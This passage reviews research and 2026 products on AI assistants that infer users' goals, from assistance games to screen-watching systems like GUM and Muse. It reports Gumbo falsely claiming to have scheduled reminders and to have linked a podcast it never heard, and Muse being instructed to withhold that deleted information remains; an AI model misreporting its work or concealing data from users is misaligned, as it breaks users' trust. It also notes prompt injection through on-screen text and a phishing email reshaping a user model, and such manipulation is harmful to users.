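The search uses these predictions as follows:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws a likely action for the person.
3. It works out the new situation and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might be building.
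4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not explored, estimates the future reward from there, and updates its estimates for the actions that led to it.

After many repetitions, the assistant favours the actions the search has chosen most often. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a wall continues in brick. Placing the brick then has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability is only 0.3, because there might be a window, the expected reward is −0.4 and the assistant can leave that spot to the person. Horvitz's threshold applies here too, at a probability of 0.5. During training the software has the plan, so the network can learn from its wrong guesses.

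The table shows results on new houses with a simulated person, who had limited time and did not always finish.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero cut the simulated person's work by about a fifth, and the two finished more of the house. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. The assistant was no help without a memory of earlier actions.

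### The simulated person matters too

An assistant that learns to suit a simulated person can still fail with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Some acted to maximise reward, others imitated recordings of five people building houses, and the rest combined imitation with planning. The table shows one of each kind.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
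|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising simulations were too fast and predicted people badly, and assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with the other simulations. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The combined simulations produced the best assistants overall, so the researchers used one to train the assistant they tested with people.

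Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in varying order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan. The imitation-trained assistant had learned to predict builders' actions and then to copy an expert helper, much as chatbots learn from text and then from example answers.

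On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

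This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce an assistant that is useful to real people, which most systems trained on simulated users have not shown. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the way companies train chatbots. The rival assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, and the researchers did not include one trained on human ratings because they found the method hard to apply to the game. The builders also had a complete, unchanging plan in front of them, whereas a writer who asks for help with a section does not, and nobody can score each sentence as right or wrong.

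### Separating goals from mistakes

To infer a goal from behaviour, an assistant needs some assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't learn this assumption from behaviour alone. They call the link between a person's reward and their actions a "planner", which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Many combinations of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. A traveller who always books the fast flight might fit any of these descriptions:

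| What the traveller wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Fast flights | They pick what they want |
| Slow flights | They always pick what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | They book fast flights out of habit |
| To do exactly what they do, whatever it is | They pick what they want |

More bookings cannot help distinguish the four descriptions, because all four predict the same bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as it would in the worst case.

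Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Wanting slow flights and always choosing wrongly is about as simple as wanting fast flights and choosing well, because the program only has to reverse both the reward and the planner. The last two rows are among the simplest explanations, since they need little beyond a description of the behaviour.

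A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. In one well-known experiment, getting people to think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description would need to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments for this last step but present it as a conjecture, and the reversed reward is a problem even without it.

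They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so the result doesn't make the task hopeless. If a traveller always books fast flights, hardly anyone would believe that he wants slow ones and books the wrong flight every time, because people assume that others are at least a little competent.

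Less extreme mistakes are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose the traveller always takes the first flight on the list, and the fast one happens to come first each time. Their choices then give no evidence about whether time matters, so the probability that it does should stay at 0.5. But after ten bookings, an assistant using the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 would be more than 99.99% sure that time matters.

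### How much harm a wrong assumption does

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one simulation, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An assistant that expects only random errors concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. When the assistant knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made their goals easier to infer.

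The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the cheap flight had sold out, a traveller who cares about price may have booked the fast one. An assistant that thinks both were available will count the booking as evidence that time matters. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme cases, such errors push the assistant strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

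People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone who tries a different airline on each trip might look careless to an assistant that assumes they already know their favourite. In simulations of this kind of repeated choice, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that assistance that ignored the person's learning could be worse than no assistance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a robot was set to assume its teacher was, and found that a middle value worked best. The robot learned nothing from the demonstration if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfect behaviour it could not distinguish between the many goals that shared the same ideal path.

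### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the assumption does not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how fast errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model of the person. It shows that someone could construct a bias that barely changes a person's behaviour but makes the inferred reward almost completely wrong. However, the bias would have to distort exactly the actions the assistant happened to observe, which seems unlikely in practice.

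Under a further assumption, the errors stay in proportion:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between the person's real and predicted behaviour (a KL divergence), and c is a constant that describes how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The assumption is roughly that people don't switch away from an option and back again as it becomes more valuable. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, but the assumption held for many natural biases. In their experiments, which included people playing a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large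 errors in the reward.

Hong and colleagues show what happens when a model of a person is nearly right, and their result makes it worthwhile to improve such models. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question of how anyone could tell from behaviour that a model is nearly right. Hong and colleagues assume from the start that a correct model of the person would identify one true reward.

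Other work relies less on the inferred reward. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that learns a person's biases and reward together, but only gives advice and leaves the decision to them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes one that doesn't infer the reward and instead tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, for example by keeping useful options open. This is safer when the assistant has little idea what someone wants, but such an assistant can't tell a traveller which of two flights to book.

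Conversation also helps, because a traveller can say, "I only took that flight because the other one was full." The assistant still has to interpret this remark, as it would any other behaviour, so it must assume that people are usually sincere and roughly right about themselves. That assumption is easier to defend than a formula for all their errors, and it lets the assistant learn about a mistake from the person who made it.

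### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot this way. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user had not noticed. They have not tested this plan, and it would bring back the problems of simulated users.

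Two later systems use assistance games to guide an existing language model, with no further training. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the user has one fixed goal from a known list. In its example, someone begins with "buy cake ingredients", then decides on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later adds "no dairy". The paper's method, GOOD, keeps several sets of possible goals, written in plain words. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The assistant acts on the sets that win these comparisons most consistently and can ask about the others.

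Across simulated shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. A separate test by Ma and colleagues, using 30 multiple-choice questions, suggests that proposing the right goal is harder than ranking it. When the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, GOOD's tournament always ranked one of them first, while simpler prompts succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the language model had to produce the candidates itself, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the simpler prompts.

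*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to the choice between asking and acting. Its system, REVOIR, also lists several possible goals with weights. It then simulates how the user would answer a question, what it would do next and how well that would serve each goal. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the effort of reading and answering it.

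REVOIR also accounts for users who correct a finished answer. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which itinerary a traveller wants. The right one is worth 10 points, the wrong one 0, and asking a question that settles the matter subtracts 1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9. If the traveller can correct a wrong draft and lose only 1 point, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the assistant should write the draft without asking. Asking is better again once a correction subtracts more than 2.5 points, which could easily happen with a ticket the traveller cannot return.

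On a set of ambiguous questions, only REVOIR reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections when simulated users could correct answers. Without corrections, choosing clarifying questions by information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but required more of them. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not make them better at deciding when to ask, and they generally asked less.

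In simulated household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it was given examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR's figure fell to about 50%, so some of its success came from information about what people tend to want.

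To guard against wrong models, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a different simulated user from the one inside it. The system also still performed fairly well when the simulated user was inattentive. They have not yet tested it with real people. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

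## General user models: inferring needs from everything on the screen

AssistanceZero could infer a house plan from a builder's actions because nearly everything the builder did concerned the house. On an ordinary computer, the evidence for one goal is spread across many programs. Someone may have a wedding invitation in a messaging app and a bank balance on a website, and mention neither to an assistant. Shaikh and colleagues designed the general user model (GUM) to combine this evidence. It observes the screen and keeps written statements about the user, which other programs can search with the user's permission.

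### From screenshots to statements

GUM takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. A language model then updates the collection in three steps:

1. It explains what the transcript suggests about the user and turns this into short statements. Each gets a confidence between 0 and 1 and a score for how quickly it will go stale.
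2. It retrieves earlier statements on similar subjects and classifies them as practically identical, related or unrelated.
3. It revises the related statements in the light of the new ones and gives the result a new confidence.

GUM keeps the reasoning and observations behind each statement. Users can read the statements, and edit, add or delete them.

In one example from the paper, GUM has recorded that a user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 0.6. When it detects the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it combines the two observations into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 1.0. The language model generates this number after reading the old and new evidence, rather than calculating it as Bayes' rule would require. The number looks too high here, because the revised statement is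 stronger than either of the observations it combines.

When GUM searches its statements, it multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2 × α × age in days), where α is the statement's staleness score. If α is 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week. At 0.6, it keeps 30% after a day and almost none after a week. Lumière's experts set such rates by hand, but GUM's language model sets one for each statement, so "is a PhD student" can stay relevant longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

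### The wedding and the suit

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo on top of GUM. In their main example, a friend sends the user a wedding invitation, and GUM infers that the user is probably going to a wedding in Chicago (confidence 0.8). Gumbo retrieves related statements that the user owns no suitable formal clothes (0.6) and needs to budget (0.5). A language model uses these to write five suggestions, including a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. Gumbo can run the search itself and show the results. It is supposed to leave irreversible steps, such as ordering a suit, to the user.

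The user never said they needed a suit, so the suggestion depends on several guesses all being right. If the first two statements were independent, the chance that the user was going and had nothing to wear would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Gumbo has to decide whether a suggestion this uncertain is worth interrupting the user for.

It uses a version of Horvitz's rule. Let p be the probability that the user would value the suggestion, B the benefit if they do, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a chance to help. The expected utilities are:

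- Interrupting: p × B − (1 − p) × F
- Staying silent: −p × M

Interrupting is better when p × B − (1 − p) × F is greater than −p × M. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + F + M) > F, so the threshold is:

p* = F ÷ (B + F + M)

Suppose showing the suit search is worth 6 if the user wants it and −3 if not, while staying silent is worth −2 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Gumbo should then show the suggestion when p is above 3 ÷ 11, or about 0.27. At p = 0.48, showing it has an expected utility of 1.32 and staying silent −0.96, so Gumbo should show it. At p = 0.2, the figures are −1.2 and −0.4, so Gumbo should stay silent.

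The formula can count the same harm twice. If the only harm in staying silent is that the user goes without the help, B already covers it, and adding M makes the assistant interrupt too readily. Without M, the threshold in this example would be 0.33.

The way Gumbo gets its numbers is a bigger weakness. LookOut learned its probabilities from labelled messages, and users could change its utilities. In Gumbo, one language model writes the suggestion, estimates p, and scores the benefit (B) and both costs (F and M) from 1 to 10. If it overrates its own suggestions, it will probably inflate both p and B, and each error makes an interruption more likely. If it gives B, F and M the same score, the threshold is one third, whatever the score is. Shaikh and colleagues report no check of these scores against users' judgements.

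In practice, many suggestions still got through. Shaikh and colleagues explain that Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, while the annoyance of one more suggestion depends on how many the user has just seen. They therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

This cap limits interruptions, but it still allows 60 an hour and doesn't favour the best suggestions. Another option is to raise F, the penalty for a false alarm, for each recent interruption. If each one added 3 to F in the example, the threshold would rise from 0.27 to 0.43 after one interruption and 0.53 after two, so each further suggestion would need a higher probability to be shown.

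### How accurate the statements were

The first test used email, which is easier to control than a whole screen. Eighteen people each exported their last 200 emails, and GUM read them in order. The participants then judged whether statements about them were accurate and compared the full system with two simpler versions.

| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score (lower is better) | Comparisons won |
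|---|---|---|---|
| Full GUM | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| No retrieval or revision | 74% | – | 42% |

All three versions were about equally accurate. Retrieval and revision mainly improved the confidence scores and produced statements that people preferred. Every statement with the top score was accurate, but the full system's 180 statements were spread across confidence levels, so only some of them had the top score.

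The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is accurate and 0 if it is not. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, and giving every statement 0.76, GUM's average accuracy, would score about 0.18. GUM's 0.17 is only slightly better. Most of its error came from underconfidence, which is safer for an assistant than overconfidence.

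### Five days with Gumbo

Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It only observed for the first 24 hours, then made suggestions for the other four days. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate. The Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have been if every statement had been given a confidence of 0.5. This was again mostly because the confidences were too low.

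Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant was planning a move across the country. Gumbo had information about their budget and roommate, worked backwards from the moving date and found moving services, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another participant liked to start a rough outline whenever they came across a new idea. Gumbo detected this habit and, without being asked, wrote an outline connecting a new framework to their research.

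About 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a game, but it had no access to the computer's notifications. It also claimed to connect a podcast to another participant's work without having listened to the podcast. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the suggestion finally got them to listen to it. Gumbo also often offered help with tasks people were finishing or had already finished.

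These results show that watching the screen can reveal needs people would not have thought to mention. Whether Gumbo saved time overall is still unknown, because the study had no comparison assistant and the participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance. Some accurate statements were also unwelcome. One participant wanted to see only the suggestions and hide any statements that judged their abilities, even true ones.

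### Behaviour latticing: from actions to motives

Like the Spanish learner who kept asking for translations, a student who has a chatbot do their homework may still want to learn the subject. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reason for the behaviour, for example that the student has taken on too much and has no time to learn.

The method begins with factual observations from one day. A language model groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. It then repeats the process with insights from several days. An observation can belong to more than one group. For example, juggling administrative tasks may suggest that someone is overcommitted when grouped with their volunteering for more, or that they are procrastinating when grouped with important work they haven't finished.

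Nine people rated these insights and GUM's statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, while GUM's statements scored −0.37. For accuracy, the insights scored 1.30 and GUM's statements scored 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that is only weak evidence that the two were equally accurate. Statements about someone's motives are likely to be wrong more often than statements about which timer they use.

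The researchers then used the insights to guide an agent called Dawn. When a student was preparing a research presentation, an ordinary agent proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that the student used AI partly to cope with gaps in their knowledge, so it proposed a practice session with questions the examining committee might ask. Across 35 tasks, 12 other participants rated Dawn's proposals 4.60 out of 7 for meeting their underlying needs, and proposals based only on the task 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

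Most of these ratings were for proposals, which are easier to like than finished work. In a smaller test, the agent completed 72% of the proposals it attempted, with an average quality of 3.78 out of 7.

Inferring motives also makes mistakes more personal. In one insight, the system treated a participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from research. The participant agreed that cooking and research competed for time but didn't think this was a problem, and wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The system's insights about another participant were skewed because it had watched them only during spring break.

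### Asking users to correct their life goals

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, consider higher-level goals, which a person pursues for months or years. They argue that more observation cannot always identify these goals. A person comparing house prices in another city may want stability for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong. The searches could look the same, which makes this a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

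Their system, Tempo, therefore begins with 12 questions about the user's circumstances and lets the user correct its conclusions. It organises what it sees into four levels. In examples from Sapkota's own use:

- **Operation:** searching for news about a footballer's retirement.
- **Action:** following up on a conversation about football.
- **Activity:** managing homesickness through food, music, news and family messages.
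- **Striving:** preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

Users can reword, move, merge or remove items, and later inferences must be consistent with these changes. Tempo interpreted messages about research paperwork as an effort to build a professional network. When Sapkota removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the strivings.

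Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated 80% of its strivings at least somewhat accurate, compared with 79% for versions without the questionnaire or without both the questionnaire and the hierarchy. The questionnaire did make individual strivings fit people's priorities better, and the hierarchy made the whole set more representative of what they cared about. The hierarchy also made mistakes easier to trace. With it, 93% of people said they could see how Tempo had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% when they had only the screenshots.

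The questionnaire sometimes had too much influence. One participant pointed out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Others could see that a striving was wrong but not what should replace it, and wanted Tempo to propose alternatives. Some accepted flattering strivings without checking the evidence. People readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions of personality, so a participant saying "this is me" is limited evidence that an inference is right. The depth ratings for behaviour latticing have the same limitation.

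Being watched also changed how people behaved. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Tempo may therefore have inferred goals from unusually disciplined behaviour. Others gradually forgot that it was running, which probably made their behaviour more natural but also meant they wouldn't think to pause it.

### The Audit module and contextual integrity

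GUM tries to protect users' privacy without relying on them to remember to do it. Its Audit module applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about an illness, but usually not for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. A list of forbidden subjects would not be enough, because whether a fact is private depends on the exchange.

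Before GUM adds an observation, the module retrieves stored information about the user's sharing habits. It then assesses whether the user is disclosing something new, what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether GUM should have it. For example, the module should block a bank password typed by a professor who discusses money only with a spouse, but allow a work email about a conference.

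In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the 180 statements from the full system as violations of their privacy. Two came from someone who was surprised to see friends named, and three from someone whose GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests. The phishing case is also a security problem, because a stranger could change an assistant's model of its user by sending a message. During the five-day study, the module wrongly inferred that it could save sensitive topics from the fact that one participant had discussed them with other people, which does not imply consent to software storing them.

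Privacy depends on where the system runs as well as what it filters. Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping a GUM on the user's own computer or private servers. In their studies, the models ran on servers that only the research team could access. One participant said they would "never install this thing" without knowing and trusting its maker. Tempo stored its records locally but sent data to Google's cloud for processing. Sapkota and colleagues warn that Tempo's hierarchy may be more sensitive than any single screenshot, because it combines weeks of behaviour into an account of someone's motives, and recommend protecting it like a password.

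### People who never agreed

The friend who sent the wedding invitation did not agree to let GUM read it. The Audit module checks whom information concerns, but it learns only the user's sharing habits. If the user shares everything, the module would learn to be permissive with other people's private information as well.

This kind of software became controversial when privacy and security researchers criticised Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of the screen. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature for developers* compared Chronicle to Recall when OpenAI released it in April 2026. Storing such a record on the user's computer may keep it from the company that made the software. But someone who breaks into the computer then finds a long history in one place, including messages from people who never chose to be recorded.

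OpenAI has responded by telling users to get permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* quotes its instruction not to record meetings or communications without the other people's consent. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* similarly advises users to pause Chronicle's successor for communications unless the people involved have agreed. This is reasonable for a scheduled meeting, but with a tool that runs all day it would mean pausing for almost every incoming message, which few people are likely to do.

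### What the assistants of 2026 observe

Some consumer products now collect evidence nearly as broad as GUM's, although they do not all watch the screen.

| Product | What it observes | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Chronicle (April 2026) | Images of the screen | OpenAI's servers process selected images; written memories stay on the Mac |
| OpenAI's Computer History (August 2026) | Clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps | Written memories stay on the Mac, but go to OpenAI when a request uses them |
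| Meta's Muse (September 2026) | Conversations and the accounts a user connects, such as email and Instagram | A separate virtual computer for each user in Meta's cloud |

Chronicle gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a memory of what users had been doing, so they had less to explain. It deleted screen images after six hours, but OpenAI's *Chronicle* warned that the feature stored memories unencrypted and increased the risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it reads. That text could come from any web page or email on the screen.

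Computer History replaced Chronicle. According to 9to5Mac, it gets its information from the Mac's accessibility features, which report what the user does in each program. It takes no screenshots, records no sound and skips private browsing, as Daniel Vaughan (2026) explains. It is off by default, and users choose which apps and websites it covers. MacStories reports that Computer History deletes the event files after 48 hours. Its record is narrower than Chronicle's, but what users type can still reveal a great deal, and the summaries remain after the event files are deleted.

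In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a version of ChatGPT that continuously monitors the user's screen, meetings and calls could appear within six months, according to IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026). For example, it would help someone write a sales email by drawing on the customer's history and earlier conversations. Altman said that users would control what it could access and that it would act only with authorisation. Other people on a call would depend on the user's choices about access.

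Other assistants already offer help without being asked. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes services, including Muse and OpenAI's Dots, that monitor inboxes, calendars and to-do lists and select what to bring to the user's attention. Siegler, an investor and blogger, found in early testing that Muse and Dots both struck a good balance between being useful and being annoying or "creepy".

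Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Meta says it does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, and users can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models.

For *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), TIME reviewed the instructions Muse follows and found that every hour it updates pages about the user and about people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who do not use Muse. The pages cover how people met, what they share and what they argue about. Muse also looks for goals that users "have not said out loud". Meta did not dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers information about others that users choose to share.

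Muse also learns which nudges get a response. One example in its instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". This could help it avoid nudging people at bad times, but people may respond late at night because they are tired. As with acceptance rates, a response doesn't show that the nudge helped, so Muse could get better at persuading people without helping them more.

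Users can inspect the files where Muse keeps its notes, which is more than many assistants allow. They can also tell it to forget something, but the original message may remain in the chat, and TIME found an instruction for Muse not to mention this. Muse has since launched in the UK, where data regulators are watching it, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*.

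At launch, Meta promised to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Meta would then be unable to read the pages about a user's friends, but the user's Muse would still write them.

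## Just-in-time objectives: inferring the goal from the work in hand

GUM and Muse collect evidence for days or weeks to work out what someone needs. To help a writer with one section, an assistant may only need to see that section. Lam and colleagues developed this idea in a paper released in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They claim that a person's long-run aims are hard to model, but an assistant can often tell what the person is trying to do now from what they are working on. They compare this to calculus, where even a complicated curve looks like a straight line over a short enough stretch. A "just-in-time objective" is the system's written guess at the person's immediate goal.

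Lumière could only choose from a set list of problems, but a language model can write an objective as specific as "respond to Reviewer 2's critique about sampling".

The method is meant to make a model's advice less generic. When Lam and colleagues asked a language model about a draft of their own introduction, it suggested breaking up sentences and replacing technical phrases. They attribute this to developers training models for many purposes at once, long before anyone knows what a particular user will need. A specific objective stated at the time of use should override that default.

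They tested only half of the claim, because they measured how accurate short-term objectives are but didn't try to infer long-term ones. Tempo, the system that infers goals lasting months or years, offers some evidence for the other half. When Sapkota and colleagues removed both its questionnaire and its hierarchy, its conclusions scored far lower on how well they reflected what mattered to people. One participant said the conclusions felt like "things that I just do". But people still rated most of them at least somewhat accurate, so long-term goals may be harder to infer but still possible.

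### From a screenshot to an objective

The method uses a language model in three steps:

1. **Infer.** The model receives a screenshot, some text or a file, and writes several candidate objectives. Each has a name, a description of one or two sentences, and a weight from 1 to 10 for how important the goal seems to the user.
2. **Generate.** The system adds the chosen objective to the instructions for whatever it is producing, such as feedback on a draft, and generates several candidates.
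3. **Rank.** A model scores each candidate for how well it serves the objective, and the system keeps the best.

In the first step, the model works through a series of questions, revising its list of goals as it goes. It identifies which program is open and whether the user is writing the text or only reading it. It also identifies the document's type, audience and stage of completion, then compares the document with an ideal version to find what is missing. Finally, it predicts how the user would react to different kinds of help, such as a grammar checker or advice on structure.

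Ranking can remove answers that only sound relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is "Strengthen the narrative argument". Some candidate feedback says narrative is important but gives no advice on adding one, so it gets a low score.

The weight from 1 to 10 can't serve as p in Horvitz's rule because it isn't a probability. An objective the user probably doesn't have could still get a weight of 9 because it would matter a lot if they did have it. The system also has no threshold below which it asks or waits, and by default it goes ahead with the top-weighted objective. This is fairly safe when the output is advice in a side panel, but it would be riskier for an assistant that edited the draft directly.

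### Poppins: building a tool for the task

Lam and colleagues used the method in Poppins, a browser extension with two modes. Poppins-experts gives feedback from the viewpoints of simulated experts, using background material from a web search. Poppins-tools writes a small working program for the task.

The paper follows a fictional researcher, Mary, who is writing the system description in a paper of her own. She clicks a button to capture her browser window, and Poppins infers two objectives, "Enhance technical clarity" (weight 9) and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" (weight 8). It chooses the first and creates three experts. One of them, a specialist in systems architecture, comments that Mary's paper should explain how other systems would connect to hers.

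Mary then opens a design program to draw a diagram of the system. Poppins captures the new screen and infers a different objective, "Create clear visual representations of the AI system". It proposes three tools:

- a program for arranging and connecting the parts of a diagram
- a gallery of diagram templates
- a program that makes colours and styles consistent.

It selects the first and writes the code, which a model then checks and improves. The finished tool appears beside Mary's work with blocks already labelled with the parts of her system. She tries several layouts and presses a button for feedback. The feedback from the simulated expert is that the difference between "goals" and "objectives" is confusing, which gives Mary the idea of adding a worked example to the figure.

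Mary can change the objective, the tool's design or the experts. For each, she can pick another candidate, rewrite the current one, add her own or delete one. If Poppins had wrongly inferred that she wanted a more colourful figure, she could correct that objective directly. With an ordinary chatbot, she would have to guess from the bad result what had gone wrong.

Poppins takes one to three minutes to infer and apply an objective, much longer than a chatbot needs to reply. Lam and colleagues accept that only a better result justifies the wait. The delay is a particular problem for short-lived goals, because the writer may have moved on to the methods by the time a tool for fixing the introduction is ready.

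### Two studies of accuracy and usefulness

In the first study, 14 university students captured browser windows during three days of ordinary work. A script selected five captures from each student, giving 70 contexts. The students rated objectives and compared outputs for four of their five contexts, so the study 1 figures below are based on 56 contexts. In the second study, 205 people recruited online each uploaded two screenshots, giving 410 contexts. Both groups compared the experts, tool designs and feedback that the model produced with an objective to those it produced without one.

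| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of objectives (−3 to 3) | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Objectives rated accurate or very accurate | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Average usefulness of objectives (−3 to 3) | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Objectives rated useful or very useful | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Preferred the experts chosen with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the tool design made with an objective | 73.2% | 66.3% |
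| Preferred the feedback written with an objective | 71.4% | 66.1% |

The version without an objective used the same model, screenshot and prompt, so the win rates measure the gain from stating an objective, not from seeing the screen. One participant's screenshot showed a handbook for teaching assistants, with an unresolved comment asking for a clearer description of their role. Without an objective, the model suggested a tool for comparing courses. With the objective "Enhance TA role description", it suggested a tool that would address the comment by adding concrete examples of a teaching assistant's responsibilities.

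Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning involved in writing an objective. The main model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer models may do more of this reasoning without a separate step. An experiment that gave both versions the same amount of reasoning could settle this.

Neither study compared the method with an assistant that asked a clarifying question or used the person's history, so we can't tell whether one screenshot is better evidence than the answer to one good question or the user's last ten edits.

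In the second study, participants answered something close to a multiple-choice question before seeing any outputs. They chose the most important goal for their task from the three top-weighted objectives, shown in random order, or wrote their own. The system used that choice to produce its outputs, while the version without an objective never received it. The win rates of 66–71% therefore include the benefit of the user's answer.

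Participants chose the top-weighted objective in 42.9% of cases, the second in 29.5% and the third in 25.4%. Picking at random from three would match their choice about a third of the time, so the weights helped only a little. If Poppins had acted on its top objective, it would have missed the user's first choice in more than half of cases. The objective could still be right, since a person can want both a clearer argument and better examples, but the mismatch is a good reason to show users the list before spending three minutes building a tool.

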